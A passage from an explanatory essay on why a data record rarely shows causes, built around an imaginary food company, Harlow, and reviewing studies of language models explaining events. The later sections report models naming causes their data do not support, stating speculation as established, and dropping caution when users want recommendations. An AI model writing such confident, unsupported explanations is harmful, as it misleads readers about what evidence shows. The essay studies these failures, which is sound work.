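Several of these faults could appear in a report on Harlow. Suppose that its prices rose 9% over the year, that the recalled soup was the best seller among its 600 products, and that a small rival, Maddock Meals, doubled its revenue from $3 million to $6 million. All these sentences would be accurate:

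| Fault | Sentence | What readers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking, or choosing only favourable facts | Harlow's revenue beat the average forecast. | The shares fell 6% |
| Scope dilution, or making a problem look small against a very broad background | The recall affects one of Harlow's 600 products. | It is the best seller |
| Unequal baselines, or comparing growth from very different starting points | Maddock grew 100% and Harlow 8.4%. | Maddock added $3 million and Harlow $32 million |
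| Misused metric, or treating a measure as evidence of something else | Harlow's sales rose 8.4%. | After the price rise, it sold about 0.5% less food |

If the record held the necessary figures, all four sentences would pass a number check. They should also pass a check by a judge model that compares each one with the sources, because the fault is an omission. Fu and colleagues recommend assessing the whole report instead of isolated claims.

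Software can add some of the missing context automatically. For example, whenever it prints a growth rate, it could also print the change in prices and the amount in dollars. This works only for known sources of distortion, such as inflation and small starting figures.

Cherry-picking can also happen earlier, when the source documents are chosen. A search for the documents most relevant to Harlow will favour those that Harlow published itself. If all four documents retrieved were its press releases, the article could be faithful to every source and still present only the company's side. Having a person choose the documents doesn't guarantee balance either. Juárez Gambino and colleagues kept that step manual partly so that the material would be "aligned with the intended narrative", and a reporter with a firm idea of the story might leave out the analyst who disagreed. A newsroom could at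 least require one document from outside the company before the system writes the article.

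## Why a data record seldom establishes a cause

Even a newsroom with balanced sources may be unable to say why Harlow's shares fell. Its record supports the 6% fall but no explanation of it, and the same goes for most records of figures. The argument has five steps:

1. A grounded report may state only what follows from its record by stated operations, such as copying or arithmetic.
2. A causal claim is partly about what would have happened otherwise. "The recall caused the fall" implies that without the recall, Harlow's shares would have fallen less or not at all.
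3. Harlow's record, like most records, contains only what happened.
4. What happened does not settle what would have happened otherwise.
5. So the record alone does not support the causal claim.

A statement about what would have happened if something had been different is a counterfactual. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the fourth step a mathematical basis. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions into three layers:

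| Layer | Their example | A similar question about Harlow |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? | Do food companies' shares tend to fall on days when they recall a product? |
| Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | If Harlow recalls a soup, will its shares fall? |
| Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Was it the recall that brought Harlow's shares down? |

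They prove that data from one layer almost always leave questions in the layers above it open. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power helps. Harlow's record belongs to the seeing layer, while a sentence about why the shares fell belongs to the imagining layer.

Different causes can produce the same record. In one imaginary stock market, recalls frighten investors, who then sell. In another, investors ignore recalls but hear about factory faults from suppliers, and each fault leads investors to sell and the company to recall its product on the same day. In both markets, shares fall on every recall day and on no other day, so even a thousand years of records would look identical. But cancelling a recall would prevent the fall only in the first market. In the second, the fault is a confounder, a common cause that makes one of its effects look like the cause of another.

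### Three explanations for one fall

At least three explanations fit every figure in Harlow's record, and they disagree about what would have happened otherwise:

| Explanation | What happened | Would the shares have fallen if revenue had been $430 million? | Without the recall? | If the market had been steady? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High hopes | Investors had bought the shares in advance, expecting about $430 million | No | Yes | Yes |
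| Recall | Investors sold when they heard that Harlow had recalled its best-selling soup | Yes | No | Yes |
| Market | A surprise rise in interest rates brought down shares of every kind | Yes | Yes | No |

The high-hopes explanation is plausible even though Harlow beat its forecast. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), which measures price moves around 1.68 million news events, notes that shares often fall on plainly good news. Each of the three explanations could also account for part of the fall.

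More fields would narrow the choice of explanations. If the record showed that the market rose that day, the market explanation would be hard to defend, but the other two would remain, along with any that nobody had thought of.

### Objections to the argument

A newsroom could try to get round the first step with a written rule, which the support test allows. For example, if shares fall more than 5% on the day of the results, the rule might be to attribute the fall to the results. A written rule works for "strong" because the newsroom is only deciding how to use a word, but the newsroom can't decide what made investors sell. The share-price rule would be a causal assumption, and it would be wrong whenever something else caused the fall.

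A different objection to the second step is that "it would not have happened otherwise" is not a complete definition of a cause. Suppose the revenue figure and the recall would each have brought the shares down 6% on its own. The shares would still have fallen 6% without the recall, yet it would be odd to say that the recall had nothing to do with the fall. A better definition would still have to refer to situations that did not occur, such as a day with the recall and better revenue, and Harlow's record has no information about those either.

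Some data records do state causes. An accident inquiry may report that a loose valve started a fire, and a medical trial may report that a drug shortened an illness by two days. A news report can repeat either finding and attribute it to the investigators, who have already investigated the cause. The finding is only as reliable as their investigation, so a "caused" link that software added to a knowledge graph deserves much less trust.

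A trial result gives only an average effect, which answers a question in the doing layer, while news reports usually make claims about particular cases. A trial could show that aspirin relieves most headaches without establishing that it relieved a particular patient's headache, which might have gone away anyway.

The most important objection is that data can establish an effect when combined with suitable assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that these assumptions go beyond those needed to study associations. Suppose Harlow cuts the price of its soup in 100 of the 200 shops that stock it, and those 100 sell 30% more than the others. If the sales team chose the busiest shops, those shops might have sold 30% more even at the old price. If Harlow chose the shops by lottery, the two groups should be alike apart from chance, so the difference is a fair estimate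 of the price cut's effect.

The sales figures are the same in both cases, so only information about how Harlow chose the shops justifies the causal claim. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an old motto for this, "no causes-in, no causes-out". They also show how to draw assumptions as a diagram of what affects what, then work out whether the data can answer a given causal question. A grounded report could use the result if it stated the assumptions.

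Background knowledge can also make one cause far more likely than the rest. Suppose Harlow published its results at 7 a.m., the recall notice came out at 10.10, and nearly all of the fall came in the next five minutes. An editor who had thought high hopes and the recall equally likely causes should now strongly favour the recall. If the chance of that timing is 80% when the recall is the cause and 2% when high hopes are, the odds on the recall rise from even to 40 to 1. Experienced market reporters routinely reason this way without the numbers. But these percentages come from knowledge of how markets behave, and the record would also have to include the times. A report that relies on this reasoning should give the timing and say that the recall "probably" caused the fall.

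Finally, some explanations are only arithmetic. Suppose again that Harlow's prices rose 9% over the year. At last year's prices, this quarter's sales would have been $412 million ÷ 1.09, or about $378 million, which is $2 million less than a year earlier. So of the $32 million increase in revenue, higher prices added about $34 million and lower volumes subtracted about $2 million. A program can repeat that calculation, so the explanation passes the support test once the record has a field for prices.

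The calculation does not show what would have happened if Harlow had kept its old prices. Customers might have bought more soup, and revenue might have been only $20 million lower. "Higher prices added $34 million" accurately describes the calculation, but the calculation doesn't support the counterfactual claim that revenue would have been $34 million lower without the price rise.

### What an event study measures

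Financial researchers often estimate the effect of news on a share price with an event study, which compares the share's move with the move that the wider market would lead one to expect. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes the standard method:

1. Take the share's daily moves over a period before the event, such as 250 trading days.
2. Fit a straight line that relates them to the market's moves on the same days. The line has a starting level *a* and a slope *b*.
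3. Use the market's move on the day of the event to predict the share's move.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual move. The difference is the abnormal return.

If *R* is the share's move and *R*ₘ the market's, then

abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *R*ₘ).

Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.8 for Harlow, so its shares usually move 0.8% when the market moves 1%. If the market fell 1% on the day of the results, the method predicts that Harlow's shares would fall 0.8%. They fell 6%, so the abnormal return is −6 − (−0.8) = −5.2 percentage points. If Harlow's abnormal returns normally vary by about 1.5 points from day to day, this one is about three and a half times the usual size.

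That is strong evidence against the market explanation, because the market would have had to fall 7.5% to account for the whole move. But it does not help an editor choose between high hopes and the recall, because either would leave an abnormal return of −5.2. A fall limited to food companies' shares would also remain in that figure, unless the researcher added an index of food shares to the prediction.

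McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, list three assumptions behind the method: share prices quickly reflect new information, investors did not anticipate the event, and nothing else relevant happened at the same time. They regard the last assumption as probably the most important, because the method attributes the whole abnormal return to the event under study. Their examples of competing events include unexpected earnings, new products and the departure of a senior executive. Harlow published its results and recalled a soup on the same day, so a study of either event would attribute their combined effect on the share price to that event alone.

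Published research has the same weakness. McWilliams and Siegel reviewed 29 event studies from management journals, including one of 133 product recalls. The recall study used periods of up to 90 days on either side of the recall. Most companies have plenty of other news in six months, but the study checked for it only on the days just before and after the recall.

The method works better for averages over many events, because unrelated news tends to cancel out. MacKinlay's example covers 600 quarterly profit announcements by 30 large American companies from 1989 to 1993. He counted profits more than 2.5% above the average forecast as good news and those more than 2.5% below it as bad news.

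| Announcement | Number | Average abnormal return over the previous 20 days | On the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 189 | +1.00% | +0.97% |
| Close to forecast | 173 | +0.24% | −0.09% |
| Bad news | 238 | −0.86% | −0.68% |

Good results raised share prices on average, and about half of the gain came before the announcement. Good news can therefore already be in the price when a company publishes it, as in the high-hopes explanation. But judging by the uncertainty in MacKinlay's figures, a single company's abnormal return typically varied by about 1.4 points from day to day, more than the average effect of good news. He writes that tests on one event are "not likely to be useful". Harlow's −5.2 is large enough to stand out, but it is evidence only that something happened to the company.

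### How much of a market move news can explain

Adding more news to the record may not reveal the cause. Economists have tried this with decades of data, and much of the movement in share prices remains unexplained.

In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1988), Cutler, Poterba and Summers compared American share prices from 1926 to 1985 with news about dividends, industrial production, interest rates, inflation and other measures of the economy. They found it hard to attribute more than a third of the variation in returns to such news. Major political and military events moved prices, but less than one might expect. On 49 days with such events, the market moved 1.46% on average, compared with 0.56% on all days from 1941 to 1987.

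"What Moves Stock Prices?" lists the 50 largest daily stock-market moves since 1946 with the New York Times's explanation for each. The market fell 6.62% on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955. It fell slightly more, 6.73%, on 3 September 1946, when the newspaper found "no basic reason for the assault on prices". When prices rose 3.44% on 29 June 1962, the newspaper's main explanation was that they had fallen so far for so long that a rally was due.

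For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), more than 45 people read next-day newspaper articles about 8,049 large daily moves in 19 countries' stock markets and recorded the reason each journalist gave. Journalists gave no reason for 17% of the US moves of at least 2.5% since 1900. The share without a known cause has fallen from about 35% to 10% over the past 90 years. Smaller moves are harder to explain. In a small sample of ordinary days, 43% of articles offered no reason.

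Baker and colleagues attribute the improvement to better economic statistics, more open companies and more professional financial journalism. Journalists may also have become readier to name a cause. The study records what journalists believed, although its categories do match the dates of events such as elections and central bank announcements. It does not test whether the news was important enough to justify the size of each move. On that question, a follow-up to Cutler and colleagues' work that included the 2008 financial crisis found large moves at least as hard to explain as before, according to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*

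Some economists, however, find that news about fundamentals, such as the outlook for dividends and interest rates, largely drives share prices (Frydman, Goldberg and Mangee, *New Evidence for the Present-Value Model of Stock Prices*, 2015).

All of those studies concern whole markets. Reports on company results need explanations for single shares, which are harder to find. *R²* (Roll, 1988) used the economy, other companies in the same industry and news about the company itself to explain the returns of large companies' shares. Even with hindsight, these factors explained only about 35% of the variation in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns. Removing the dates around news reports made little difference to these figures.

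In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) examined the prices of 301 American shares minute by minute between 2015 and 2022. They found 37,452 sudden jumps, of which only about 4.3% came within three minutes of a news item about the company or a major economic announcement. They argue that many jumps arise from feedback within the market, where trading leads to more trading. However, their news feed missed some causes, such as the announcement of an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, which coincided with the largest simultaneous jump, in 248 shares at 2.13 p.m. on 24 September 2019. They also left out the start and end of each trading day, so 4.3% would be a poor guide to price jumps after results that companies publish before the market opens.

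Most of the variation in share price moves after earnings announcements remains unexplained, even though these ought to be the easiest moves to explain, because the date and the news are both known. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, tested how well AI models could account for these moves. According to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, the test covered nearly 2,000 announcements in late 2025. The gap between a company's profit and analysts' forecasts explains only about 5% of the variation in same-day moves, and the best models reached about 17%. They used details such as executives' guidance and choice of words, and they learned to treat good news as something investors often already expected.

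These percentages are shares of variation, so 17% does not mean that the models found the cause of 17 moves in 100. A low figure may also reflect a model that processes news poorly. Still, the performance of even the best of these systems does not justify software that gives a confident reason after every set of results.

Knowing the outcome makes explanation much easier. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from January to July 2026. After the effects of the market and the company's sector were removed, a day's news explained between 0.25% and 0.82% of the remaining variation, depending on the model. When the better model could also see how the share had moved, the figure rose to 15.8%. The paper calls this figure an attribution because the model had already been given the outcome.

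A model writing about Harlow is in the same position. Because the shares fell 6%, it can attribute the fall to bad news in the record, such as the recall. If they had risen 6%, it could have attributed the rise to the 8.4% growth and better-than-expected revenue in the same record. Even an explanation that fits well is weak evidence of a cause if the writer could have used the same record to explain the opposite result.

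### Four causal sentences a report can support

A grounded report can still address why something happened. It can quote someone's explanation, break a total into its parts, give an estimate and state its assumptions, or say that its data do not contain the answer.

| Form | Sentence for Harlow | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed cause | An analyst at Corven Bank blamed the fall in Harlow's shares on the soup recall. | The analyst's statement, its date and its source |
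| Arithmetic breakdown | Harlow's revenue rose $32 million, as higher prices added about $34 million and lower volumes took away about $2 million. | The change in prices |
| Estimated effect | Unexpected news about Harlow, including its results and a recall, took an estimated 5.2 percentage points off its shares, assuming that they would otherwise have followed the market as usual. | Past moves in the share and the market, the method, and the day's other news about Harlow |
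| Unknown cause | The figures behind this report do not show why Harlow's shares fell. | Nothing |

With its present fields, Harlow's record supports only the sentence about an unknown cause.

A cause attributed to an analyst is usually the easiest kind to add, and the report is faithful to its source even if the analyst is wrong. But readers may take a single analyst's view as the newspaper's own, especially in a headline. If another analyst blamed high expectations, the report should include both explanations.

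The arithmetic breakdown explains revenue, so the story shouldn't place it next to the sentence about the shares as if it explained them too. The event study cannot separate the effect of the results from the effect of the recall, so the story has to attribute the estimated effect to both together. If an editor shortened the sentence to "The recall took 5.2 points off Harlow's shares", the event study would no longer support it.

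Even a sentence saying the cause is unknown needs careful wording. The record doesn't support "Nobody knows why Harlow's shares fell," which is a claim about every investor and analyst, or "Harlow's shares fell for no reason," which is a claim about the market.

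## What models write when asked for causes

Harlow's record doesn't show why its shares fell, but a language model asked for the reason may give one anyway. Researchers have asked models to explain a student's bad night or a jump in a market price, and the models regularly named causes that their data didn't support.

A model may write such a sentence for two reasons. It may reason badly about causes, for example by overlooking that one factory defect could lead to both a recall and a fall in the share price. Or it may list the alternative explanations correctly when asked about causation, yet write "the recall sent the shares down" when asked for an article. An instruction or a check might stop a capable model from overstating its evidence, but it would not fix bad reasoning.

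### Explanations of unusual days

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 14,922 model-written explanations of unusual days for American college students. The data came from three earlier research projects, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, which had tracked students' activity and sleep and asked about their mood. A day counted as unusual if activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, below the student's own recent average. The data showed these drops but not their causes.

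Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano each explained 829 such days six times, once for each combination of three amounts of evidence and two prompts. The smallest set of evidence held activity, sleep and any mood reports for the unusual day and the two days before it. A larger set added signals such as calls, conversations and phone use, and the largest also included context such as class deadlines, location or the academic calendar. The open prompt asked what might have caused the unusual day. The bounded prompt told the model to use only the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty where the support was weak.

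Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged each explanation on 16 yes-or-no items, each describing one way of going beyond the evidence. The overreach score is the share of items marked yes:

score = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₆) ÷ 16,

where *x* is 1 if the explanation has that fault and 0 if not. The items fall into five groups. The last column gives the average share of each group's items that the judge marked under the open prompt, across the three datasets.

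| Group | Items | Example of a fault | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 3 | Naming a cause that the evidence does not support | 30–39% |
| Confidence | 3 | Presenting speculation as clear or established | 23–26% |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring a state of mind or an illness | 17–22% |
| Missing context | 3 | Treating missing data as a sign that all was normal | 2–4% |
| Timing | 4 | Putting events in the wrong order | About 0% |

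With the open prompt, the average score was 0.168 on StudentLife, 0.139 on GLOBEM and 0.142 on CollegeExperience, or between two and three faults per explanation. The bounded prompt reduced these scores to 0.098, 0.083 and 0.090. The scores look low partly because seven of the 16 items hardly ever applied, so an explanation with every fault of cause, confidence and diagnosis would score only 0.56.

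The models usually described the day correctly and kept events in order, but then added a cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. One student had been almost inactive on a day with nearly 14 hours of sleep. Under the bounded prompt, Llama wrote that the reason could not be determined conclusively but suggested interpretations anyway, and the judge marked five faults. For another inactive student, who had slept for more than 11 hours, GPT-5 nano compared the readings with those of the days before and named no cause, and the judge marked no faults.

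The models also explained readings that probably needed checking. One GLOBEM record listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a day classed as having unusually poor sleep, presumably as a result of data processing. GPT-5 nano offered possible reasons for the poor sleep.

The scoring is strict enough to count "This may suggest stress" as a fault if the data contain no sign of stress, even though the open prompt asked what might have caused the day to go as it did. A guess labelled as a guess does less harm than a diagnosis, and a student might find it useful. The judging is also uncertain. Two of the researchers independently marked 100 explanations and agreed on whether 75 of them contained any overreach, but they don't report how often the judge agreed with them.

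### More data and stricter prompts

Giving the models more data didn't reliably help. Under the open prompt, the average score on StudentLife stayed at about 0.17 regardless of the amount of evidence. It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 on GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 on CollegeExperience, but only because Llama and Qwen improved. GPT-5 nano got slightly worse on both. Under the bounded prompt, its score rose with each increase in evidence on all three datasets, for example from 0.064 to 0.087 and then 0.089 on GLOBEM.

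Extra data can suggest a story without providing evidence for it. If a student slept badly two days before a deadline, the deadline is an obvious explanation, but the data don't show that it kept the student awake. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk of an unsupported explanation is highest when the data are detailed enough to make a story plausible but not enough to establish a cause. Adding the soup recall to Harlow's record would carry the same risk.

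The bounded prompt worked much better on some models than on others. The table gives the range of each model's scores across the three datasets.

| Model | Open prompt | Bounded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.054–0.121 | 0.042–0.066 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.137–0.170 | 0.127–0.148 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.200–0.214 | 0.080–0.082 |

GPT-5 nano overreached most under the open prompt and improved most under the bounded one, while Qwen hardly changed. With the larger evidence sets, Llama sometimes did slightly worse under the bounded prompt, but its scores were so low that the difference was about a quarter of one fault. The open prompt in the published examples included mild reminders to separate observations from interpretations, so a prompt with no reminders might produce more overreach.

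All three models are small and unlikely to be chosen by a newsroom at the end of 2026, so their scores can't predict how often a leading model would overreach. Bigger models may not do better, because Llama, the smallest, overreached least. It stayed closer to the readings, while the others wrote fuller explanations, which gave them more chances to make unsupported claims. Zhu and colleagues did not measure usefulness, so a model that merely listed the readings would score perfectly.

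### When the user wants advice

Larger models are careful about causes in their answers to some prompts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four of them on six invented situations in which a company statistic suggests a cause without establishing it. In one, firms that adopted AI had cut labour costs by an average of 15%, but they might also have differed from other firms in size or industry. In another, firms that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, perhaps because they had bought the software to cut meetings.

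Each model received every statistic in two kinds of prompt, ten times each, for a total of 480 answers. The academic prompt was a request to examine the data logically from the perspective of causal relationships. The practical prompt was a request to say what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder, reverse causation or the lack of a comparison group, but not if it only gave a general warning such as "Please consider carefully".

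In a separate run, Okumura followed each practical answer with the request "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Before this request, between 7% and 18% of the answers in that run were cautious. The last column shows the share of cautious answers afterwards.

| Model | Academic prompt | Practical prompt | After the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
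| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Nearly all the cautious answers to practical prompts came from one situation, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five situations, where the user wanted to propose a plan, carry it out or explain it effectively, only 1 of 200 answers was cautious.

The models could identify the problems, since a one-sentence reminder with no hint about confounders was enough to make them do so. Their lack of caution was therefore more a failure to stay within the evidence than a failure of ability. Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful makes them less cautious when a user wants a recommendation. But the academic prompt and the reminder both mention causal relationships, while the practical prompt does not, so the models may simply discuss causation when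 a prompt mentions it.

The test was also narrow. All six situations concerned AI at work, and the prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answers although it was one of the models under test. Okumura marked 50 of its practical answers without seeing the judge's scores and gave 90% of them the same score as the judge.

The prompt "Explain to readers why Harlow's shares fell" resembles the practical prompts because it assumes there is an explanation to give. A newsroom could add the reminder as an extra step, but it would still have to read the result. The test measured whether the new answer mentioned a problem, not whether it withdrew the original claim, so a model could pass the test by listing three other possible causes and still attribute the fall to the recall. In Usman's experiment, instructions failed with several models when the article had a required field for the reason,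 so a reminder might fail there too.

### A drink called UltraSugar

The data in the sensor and business tests were not enough to identify the cause, but *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on data that were. The researchers simulated people who drank a certain beverage, along with their health, lifestyle and health awareness. The drink improved health in one version of the data and damaged it in another. The researchers gave models each version twice, changing only the drink's name.

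| Name | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini answered according to the name in all four cases. Claude ignored the name but gave the same answer for opposite data. Each model was right half the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

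Four cases with models from 2024 and early 2025 are weak evidence about today's models. The experiment's design is still useful for newsrooms, because companies have reputations too. An editor could give a model Harlow's record twice, once under the name of an admired company and once under the name of a struggling one, then compare the reasons it gives for the same 6% fall. Any difference must come from the name or from chance, and the editor could repeat the test to find out which.

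Du and colleagues also used real figures on research grants in the Netherlands. Every model they tested drew a wrong conclusion when asked whether the figures showed a bias in favour of men. Some attributed the raw difference in success rates to gender, and others to women applying in more competitive fields. A proper analysis supported neither explanation, because the differences within fields were small enough to be due to chance.

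### Causal graphs of news events

A test called LUCID comes closer to financial journalism. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, collected 937 events reported by the Guardian between September 2018 and December 2025, and asked six models to draw each event's effects on financial markets. Nobody knows the true causal graph for a real event, so the researchers tested whether each drawing helped another model forecast what happened next:

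1. The model under test receives the event's headline and summary, with 63 trading days of data on 20 market indicators, such as share indices, gold, oil and the dollar.
2. It draws arrows from the event to the indicators it affects directly, and from those to others. Each arrow has a direction of effect and a short explanation. The model also chooses whether the effects will last 7 or 15 days.
3. A separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, forecasts the indicators over that period from the past data alone.
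4. It makes the forecast again with the graph added. The graph now shows only numbered indicators, arrows and directions, so the names and explanations can't give it extra clues.

If the graph captured how the event spread through the markets, the forecast made with it should be better. Zheng and colleagues measured the average error for the indicators in the graph and the gap between the forecast and actual distributions of daily returns across all 20 indicators. The table shows how much each measure changed when the forecaster received the graph, so negative numbers are improvements.

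| Model that drew the graph | Change in average error | Change in distribution gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.0% | −2.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.9% | +6.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | +3.9% | +3.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | +3.3% | +0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.5% | +3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.7% | +6.9% |

No model's graphs improved both measures. The smallest changes, for Gemini's error and the larger Qwen model's distribution gap, could be chance.

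The researchers used two controls to test whether the content of the graphs mattered. In one, they kept a graph's shape but shuffled its indicators and chose the directions of effect at random. In the other, they substituted a graph the same model had drawn for a different event. The larger Llama model's real graphs reduced the average error more than either control did, which suggests that they contained some information about the particular event. By contrast, GPT-5's real graphs raised the error by 4.0%, while one of the controls raised it by only 1.7%.

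The main objection to LUCID is that even a perfect graph would look useless if the forecasting model could not use it. To check this, Zheng and colleagues built graphs using the markets' actual behaviour after each event. These graphs reduced the average error by 13.6% and the distribution gap by 4.7%, while shuffled versions raised the error by 12.1%. The forecaster could therefore use a graph that contained good information.

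This answers only part of the objection. The hindsight graphs included the direction of the first day's moves, which nobody could know in advance. The check also used harder forecasts. Without a graph, its average error was about six to eight times that in the main test, which may have left more room for improvement. Zheng and colleagues also ran GPT-5 and Gemini at low reasoning settings. They accept that the result still depends on the forecaster, and that a graph can help without being true. LUCID is good evidence that these graphs did not help this forecaster, but weak evidence about whether their causal claims were false.

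The written explanations are more telling for journalism. For 87 different events, Llama 3.1 8B gave essentially the same reason for a rise in gold, that investors were seeking safe assets. One of these events was Russia's announcement in February 2022 that it was withdrawing some troops from the Ukrainian border, which a market analyst had said weakened demand for gold. More than half of this model's explanations for direct effects repeated earlier ones word for word, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5 and almost none for Gemini. An editor who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect it.

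Some explanations contradicted the graph they came with. When Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's foreign secretary, refused to rule out sanctions against China, the same Llama model wrote that the dollar would strengthen but drew an arrow showing a fall. This is a failure of reasoning, or at least of consistency, and more evidence would not have fixed it. The stock sentence about gold is harder to classify, because the task required an explanation for every arrow and the model could not leave one out.

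### Matching news to price moves

Market reporters usually work in the opposite direction, starting with a price move and looking for the news behind it. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models do this for the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. People there trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price works as an estimate of the event's probability.

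For each daily price move, the model received the prices before and after the move and an average of about a dozen news articles from the preceding days. It divided its confidence among the articles and the possibility that none of them caused the move.

One contract was a bet on whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates by about a quarter of a percentage point in December 2025. Its price rose from 69 to 84 cents on the dollar. The model gave a score of 0.95 to an article reporting that the bank would consider the pros and cons of an increase. The article covered the same decision, came out before the price rose and gave a reason for it to rise. Other news could also have moved the price, but a reporter would probably have chosen the same article.

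Another contract was on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026. The contract's price fell from 32 to 22.5 cents and later recovered. The model gave a score of 0.75 to an article that reported Ethereum was trading flat and contained nothing that would explain a fall. It often chose the same article for other contracts on Ethereum's price, whether they had risen or fallen.

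A newsroom would struggle to distinguish these cases using only the scores. A threshold of 0.9 would have kept the Bank of Japan article and rejected the Ethereum one, but two examples are too few to show whether it would work in general.

The choice of model also made a large difference. The largest one tested, Qwen3.5-397B, attributed 11.9% of moves to the news, while the smaller Qwen3-32B attributed 47.8%. Both could answer that no article was responsible. Without a list of true causes, nobody can say which rate was closer to the truth, but at least one must have been badly wrong. A newsroom using the smaller model would publish about four times as many explanations of the same moves.

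Yu and colleagues report stronger results. They trained a system on such matches and tested it on later Kalshi price moves for which the larger model had found a cause. When the system was also given the article chosen with hindsight, it got the direction right for 89% of these moves. But the matching already takes direction into account. If a model picks the article that best fits a rise, another model should easily infer from that article that the price rose.

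### The pull of a coherent story

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, call the tendency to produce neat causal explanations without enough evidence "narrative bias". They argue that it comes from how models learn:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, which favours fluent and consistent text.
2. Financial data are noisy, and their signals often conflict.
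3. A model that writes fluently about such data therefore tends to join separate signals into one story and leave out those that don't fit.
4. Readers come away believing that they understand the market better than they do.

A summary of a company's call with analysts might, for instance, present a clean story of growth and omit scattered warnings. Kong and colleagues describe a related "objective bias", in which training rewards confident answers over admissions of ignorance. The two tendencies could reinforce each other in a report on Harlow. The company's revenue rose and beat the forecast, it recalled a soup, and its shares fell. These facts read badly side by side, and the easiest way to connect them is to write "Despite strong results, a recall sent Harlow's shares down 6%."

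This argument does not rest on measurement, and its first step does not explain why the models in Okumura's test wrote cautious answers to one prompt and confident ones to another, since they had presumably all learned to predict words in much the same way. Fluent text can also be cautious, as much writing by economists and statisticians is. LUCID also shows that a confident story can be incoherent, as when the dollar rose in the explanation but fell in the graph. The argument does explain well why such sentences are hard to catch, because an editor notices a clumsy sentence more easily than a smooth one with no evidence behind it.

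Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, go further and argue that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes at all. A language model calculates the probability of a text from the words in order:

*P*(text) = *P*(word 1) × *P*(word 2, given word 1) × *P*(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

A causal model instead calculates the probability of each event from its direct causes. Suppose rain makes the ground wet, and wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once a causal model is given that the ground is wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't change its prediction of how people walk. A language model's prediction still depends on the word "rain".

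The difference is real, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. The word-by-word formula holds for every text, including a textbook on causal inference, so it doesn't limit what a model can learn to write about causes. A model could also learn to give the rain no weight once it has the wet ground. Wu and colleagues make a stronger point about evidence. They found that putting true causal links into a prompt can inflate a model's score, and they suggest this helps explain why so many published results look favourable. Readers of such results therefore need to know what the prompt contained.

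### What models do well, and from what evidence

Models have done well on several causal tasks, using very different kinds of evidence. Du and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which models inferred causal relationships from only the names of the variables and outperformed traditional statistical methods. A model can work out that altitude affects temperature, and not the reverse, because people have written about both. The same reliance on names misled the models about UltraSugar. It works when the world is as people usually describe it, so it is less reliable for news, which is often about exceptions.

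The academic half of Okumura's test gave the four models a short description of a statistic as evidence and asked about causes. The models found a specific weakness in 92% to 100% of answers. This ability is useful to an editor who wants to know what is wrong with an explanation.

Working out an effect from data is harder, but guidance and tools help. Du and colleagues tested ten models on 75 questions about common mistakes in causal analysis. One is concluding that a drug works because patients who took it recovered more often overall, when it harmed both the young and the old. This can happen if young patients recover more easily and are more likely to take the drug. The easiest questions gave guidance, such as naming age as the confounder and asking the model to adjust for it. The hardest asked only whether the drug affected recovery. Models answered either directly from the data or after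 writing code to analyse it. The table shows the average percentage of available marks that three of the models earned.

| Model | Easiest questions, direct | Easiest, with code | Hardest questions, direct | Hardest, with code |
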